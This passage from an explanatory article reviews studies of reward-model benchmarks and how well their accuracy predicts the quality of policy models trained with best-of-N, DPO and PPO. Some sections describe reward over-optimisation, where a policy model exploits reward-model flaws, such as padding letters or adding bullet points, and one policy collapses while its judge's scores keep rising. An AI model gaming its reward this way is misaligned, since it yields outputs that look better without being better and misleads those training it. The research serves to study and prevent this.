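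The evidence is weaker than it appears. RMB's results include only eight conventional reward models. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the scale on the paper's summary chart ends at 0.6. Arena-Hard also normally uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, and GPT-4 labelled RMB, so the two may agree partly because both reflect the preferences of GPT-4 models. Zhou and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which they describe as slow and unstable.

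Malik and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment for RewardBench 2. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. For each of 113 reward models, they selected the answers it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87.

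All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. Malik and colleagues had tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers those models gave were right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a policy model with plenty of room to improve.

The factuality domain had the highest correlation with the results. Focus and ties had lower correlations, which Malik and colleagues explain by noting that none of the seven outside tests directly uses those skills. This problem affects any attempt to validate a broad benchmark. If the outside tests contain no letters to landlords, for example, the correlation won't reflect the value of covering them, and adding them to the benchmark may even lower the correlation.

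### Training on the scores

Frick and colleagues went further with PPE by training policy models and having people judge them. They took 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each one 16 times. Nine reward models scored the answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a copy of Llama on the pairs using DPO. They put the nine trained models and three untrained ones on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

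| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on PPE's correctness tests | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (the starting model)* | – | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
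| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the 11-point lead of the model trained with ArmoRM over the starting model could be due to chance. Frick and colleagues therefore got no detectable improvement from five of the nine reward models. The best trained model scored 44 points above the worst, which on the Arena's usual scale means it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

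Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correctness tests had a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena scores, calculated from the rounded figures in the table, and this falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

PPE had an advantage because its voters, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from the same place, Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues also chose the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which narrowed the range of those scores and made any correlation harder to find. The negative correlation they report for RewardBench therefore doesn't show how well it separates good reward models from bad ones.

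Frick and colleagues used DPO with a fixed set of answers. Malik and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the policy model keeps writing new answers during training. They ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO |
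|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy model, decent | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage and prompts, weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, but trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Benchmark scores for the nine decent, matched reward models spanned 18.7 points, but this made almost no difference to the trained policy model. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model but different teams then trained them differently. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse, though by less.

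The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the results depends almost entirely on which reward models go into the calculation. These figures come from the published scores:

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All but the weakest | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All but the three weak ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| The nine decent, matched ones | 0.71 | −0.26 |

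Removing one very weak reward model cuts the PPO correlation from 0.72 to 0.21. Removing another two weak models makes it strongly negative, because the mismatched models have high benchmark scores and poor results. The −0.26 in the last row is probably noise, since those nine results differ by only 1.2 points. The last two rows apply to a developer choosing among decent reward models, and there the benchmark is still useful for best-of-N sampling but not for PPO.

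Other benchmarks have the same problem. Among the 14 reward models left after removing the weak ones, higher benchmark scores went with worse PPO results. The correlation is −0.81 for the first RewardBench, −0.72 for both RM-Bench and PPE's correctness tests, and −0.29 for PPE's votes. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy model instead of downloading the reward model.

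The lineage rule may not hold for every method. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is built on the same Llama model that Frick and colleagues trained, yet it finished among their bottom four. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. If a reward model makes the policy model worse late in training, reporting an earlier checkpoint leaves out that decline, so the nine good reward models may differ more than their results suggest.

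### Could the weakest category matter most?

Frick and colleagues also tried scoring each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They first rescaled each category to the same mean and spread, because otherwise the hardest category would nearly always count as the weakest. As they gave each model's low scores more weight, the correlation with the Arena scores rose for nearly every measure, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80.

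Their explanation is that a policy model can exploit a weakness in any category during training. If a reward model judges code well but overrates padding in letters, training will still teach the policy model to pad its letters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the general problem reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising even after the real quality of the answers starts to fall.

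An invented example shows how the choice of score changes the ranking:

| Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 90% | 78% |
| Maths | 88% | 77% |
| Advice | 86% | 79% |
| Letters | 60% | 74% |
| **Mean** | **81%** | **77%** |
| **Minimum** | **60%** | **74%** |

Which score is the better guide depends on the kind of mistakes A makes with letters. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse the simplest case, in which a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Under those assumptions, best-of-N sampling achieves this share of the improvement that a perfect reward model would bring:

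share = sin(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

At 90% accuracy the share is 95%, and at 60% it is 31%. Over the four categories, A averages 77% and B averages 75%. A's weak category lowers its average more than its mean accuracy suggests, but A is still slightly ahead, so choosing by the minimum would give the wrong model.

Suppose instead that A's mistakes with letters are systematic, and selecting by its scores makes letters worse by half as much as a perfect reward model would improve them. A's average drops to 57%, and B is clearly better. The minimum is therefore a sensible warning sign for systematic errors but too pessimistic when errors are random, and a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind they have.

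The evidence for using the minimum is weak. A rise from 0.77 to 0.80 over nine models is far too small to distinguish from chance. The explanation also fits PPO better than the version of DPO that Frick and colleagues used. With that version, the policy model can learn from flaws in how the reward model ranked the existing 128,000 answers, but it can't search for new flaws by writing new answers. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with PPO and more reward models.

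### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Wen and colleagues were among the first to test accuracy as a predictor. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped in each. Each model took a turn as the "true" judge of quality while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They then measured how much of the possible improvement each substitute delivered:

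(quality using the substitute − starting quality) / (quality using the true judge − starting quality)

If quality starts at 2, reaches 4 with the true judge and reaches 3 with the substitute, the result is 0.5. Across the combinations, the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But substitutes with similar accuracy often gave different results. As selection became more aggressive, quality hardly fell with one true judge, but with another it fell for nearly every substitute.

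Later work has found more reasons for this. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model whose scores barely differ gives the learning algorithm very little signal, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that some mistakes do no harm and a few even help. In their simplified model of training, the push towards an answer is:

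push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose the best answer scores 1 and the policy model writes it 1% of the time. A mediocre answer scores 0.8 and appears 30% of the time, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.44. The push towards each answer is its probability times the gap between its score and the average, which is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best one. The policy model therefore shifts quickly towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would be less accurate but would get the policy model to the best answer sooner.

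Other mistakes make little difference. A reward model that scores a good answer 1 and a bad one 2 has ranked the pair wrongly, but if the policy model's answers score 3 on average, training generally discourages both because they are below average. Shang and colleagues propose a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy model's average.

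The test of adjusted accuracy involved training four small policy models with 13 reward models, three times each. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as a proxy for true quality. Adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so no single correlation is strong evidence, but the correlations were weak for all four policy models.

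Broader coverage may not be enough to make accuracy a good predictor of how well trained models turn out. In their main experiment, Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so the coverage was as good as it could be. ArmoRM both labelled the test pairs and measured the gains, so the labels matched the goal exactly. Accuracy was still a poor predictor of the gains. Results were similar when they used RewardBench 2 to measure accuracy instead.

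Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a striking example with two language models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, across the three | 20% to 40% | 37% to 62% |
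| Policy model trained on its judgments | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The three benchmarks use different prompts and kinds of label, but none of them distinguished between the two judges. Lai and colleagues argue that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as praising the bullet points in a reply that was actually better because it was kind. A policy model trained on such judgments can learn to add bullet points without making its replies any kinder.

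Two judges are too few to establish a general rule. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and assessed whether the judges' reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro by the same method, it had the fewest unsound reasons, as we'd expect if the measure partly reflects similarity to Gemini's reasoning. The collapse doesn't depend on Gemini's assessments of reasons, though, and it happened even though the judge's scores rose throughout training.

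### Has anyone tested coverage alone?

None of these studies tests coverage by itself. RMB covers more scenarios than the first RewardBench, but it also has newer answers, harder pairs, labels from GPT-4 and a best-of-N format. Any of these differences could explain its better correlations. Format matters even when coverage stays the same. Zhou and colleagues found that RMB's best-of-N scores generally predicted results better than its pairwise scores, and both cover the same 49 scenarios.

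The nearest thing to a test of coverage is an experiment in which Wen and colleagues split RewardBench's prompts into chat, hard chat, code, maths and safety. They measured accuracy in each category and compared it with the results in every category. Averaging their published rank correlations gives:

| | Accuracy and results from the same category | From different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | 0.65 | 0.52 |
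| PPO | 0.41 | 0.38 |

For best-of-N sampling, it helps to test a reward model on the kind of request it will handle. The clearest example is maths, where best-of-N results had a correlation of 0.61 with reward models' accuracy on maths, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with their accuracy in the other categories. This supports broad coverage for a general chatbot, because a benchmark without maths would have predicted maths results poorly.

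The advantage nearly disappears under PPO. Accuracy on maths was the worst of the five predictors of maths results, at 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because training on all of them changes the same policy model.

Accuracy over all five categories together predicted results better than accuracy in most single categories, with the correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 given earlier. But accuracy and results for the full set are both averaged over more prompts, so they are less noisy. In addition, the ten reward models differed only in how many training labels Wen and colleagues had flipped at random, so none had learned to be good at code and bad at advice. Broad coverage matters most when reward models do have such different strengths.

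Wen and colleagues also compared adding prompts with adding answers to each prompt. With the total number of answers fixed, adding answers to each prompt usually improved the correlation more, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. With the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra answers still helped for best-of-N sampling but made no clear difference for PPO. The new prompts came from the same five categories, so the experiment tested the effect of sample size but not of adding new scenarios.

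A narrow benchmark can predict results well if it matches the intended use. Ma and colleagues report that Personalized RewardBench, which covers only personalised question answering, correlated significantly better with results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO than earlier personalisation benchmarks. They graded the final answers with the same kind of personal rubric they had used to build the test pairs, so a close match is unsurprising. A developer with a single product could still copy the approach by building its test from the standards the finished product must meet.

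To test the effect of coverage alone, researchers would need a large pool of items with the same format, label method and sources of answers. They could draw many benchmarks of 1,000 prompts each from this pool, some covering 5 scenarios and others 40. They would need to match the benchmarks for difficulty and for the share of wrong labels, because new scenarios often bring harder judgments. Choosing a new set of five scenarios for each narrow benchmark would separate the effect of having few scenarios from the effect of picking bad ones.

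The reward models should be of similar overall quality but have different strengths, for instance because their training data contained different mixtures of code, advice and safety. Researchers should leave out deliberately bad reward models, since those would score poorly on every benchmark. They would then train the same policy model with each reward model, using prompts from all 40 scenarios, and have people judge the resulting models' answers to new requests from the same scenarios. Repeating the experiment with a policy model of a different lineage would also help.

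About 40 reward models would probably be enough to test whether broad benchmarks predict training results better than narrow ones. That number would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference if broad benchmarks correlated with the results at 0.75, narrow ones at 0.60, and the two kinds with each other at 0.9. Three training runs per model would make 120 runs, and the same runs could be used to test every benchmark drawn from the pool. This is feasible, since Shang and colleagues' main experiment took 156 runs with small policy models. Human judgments would take more resources, since Frick and colleagues needed about 2,000 votes per model to get margins of ten points.

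A rougher version needs no training. Researchers could recalculate RMB scores from random sets of 5, 10, 20 and 49 scenarios, with the same number of prompts in each set, and see how the correlation with best-of-N results changes. They would need to run many more reward models than the eight conventional ones in RMB's results, and use outside tests that cover as many kinds of request as RMB does.
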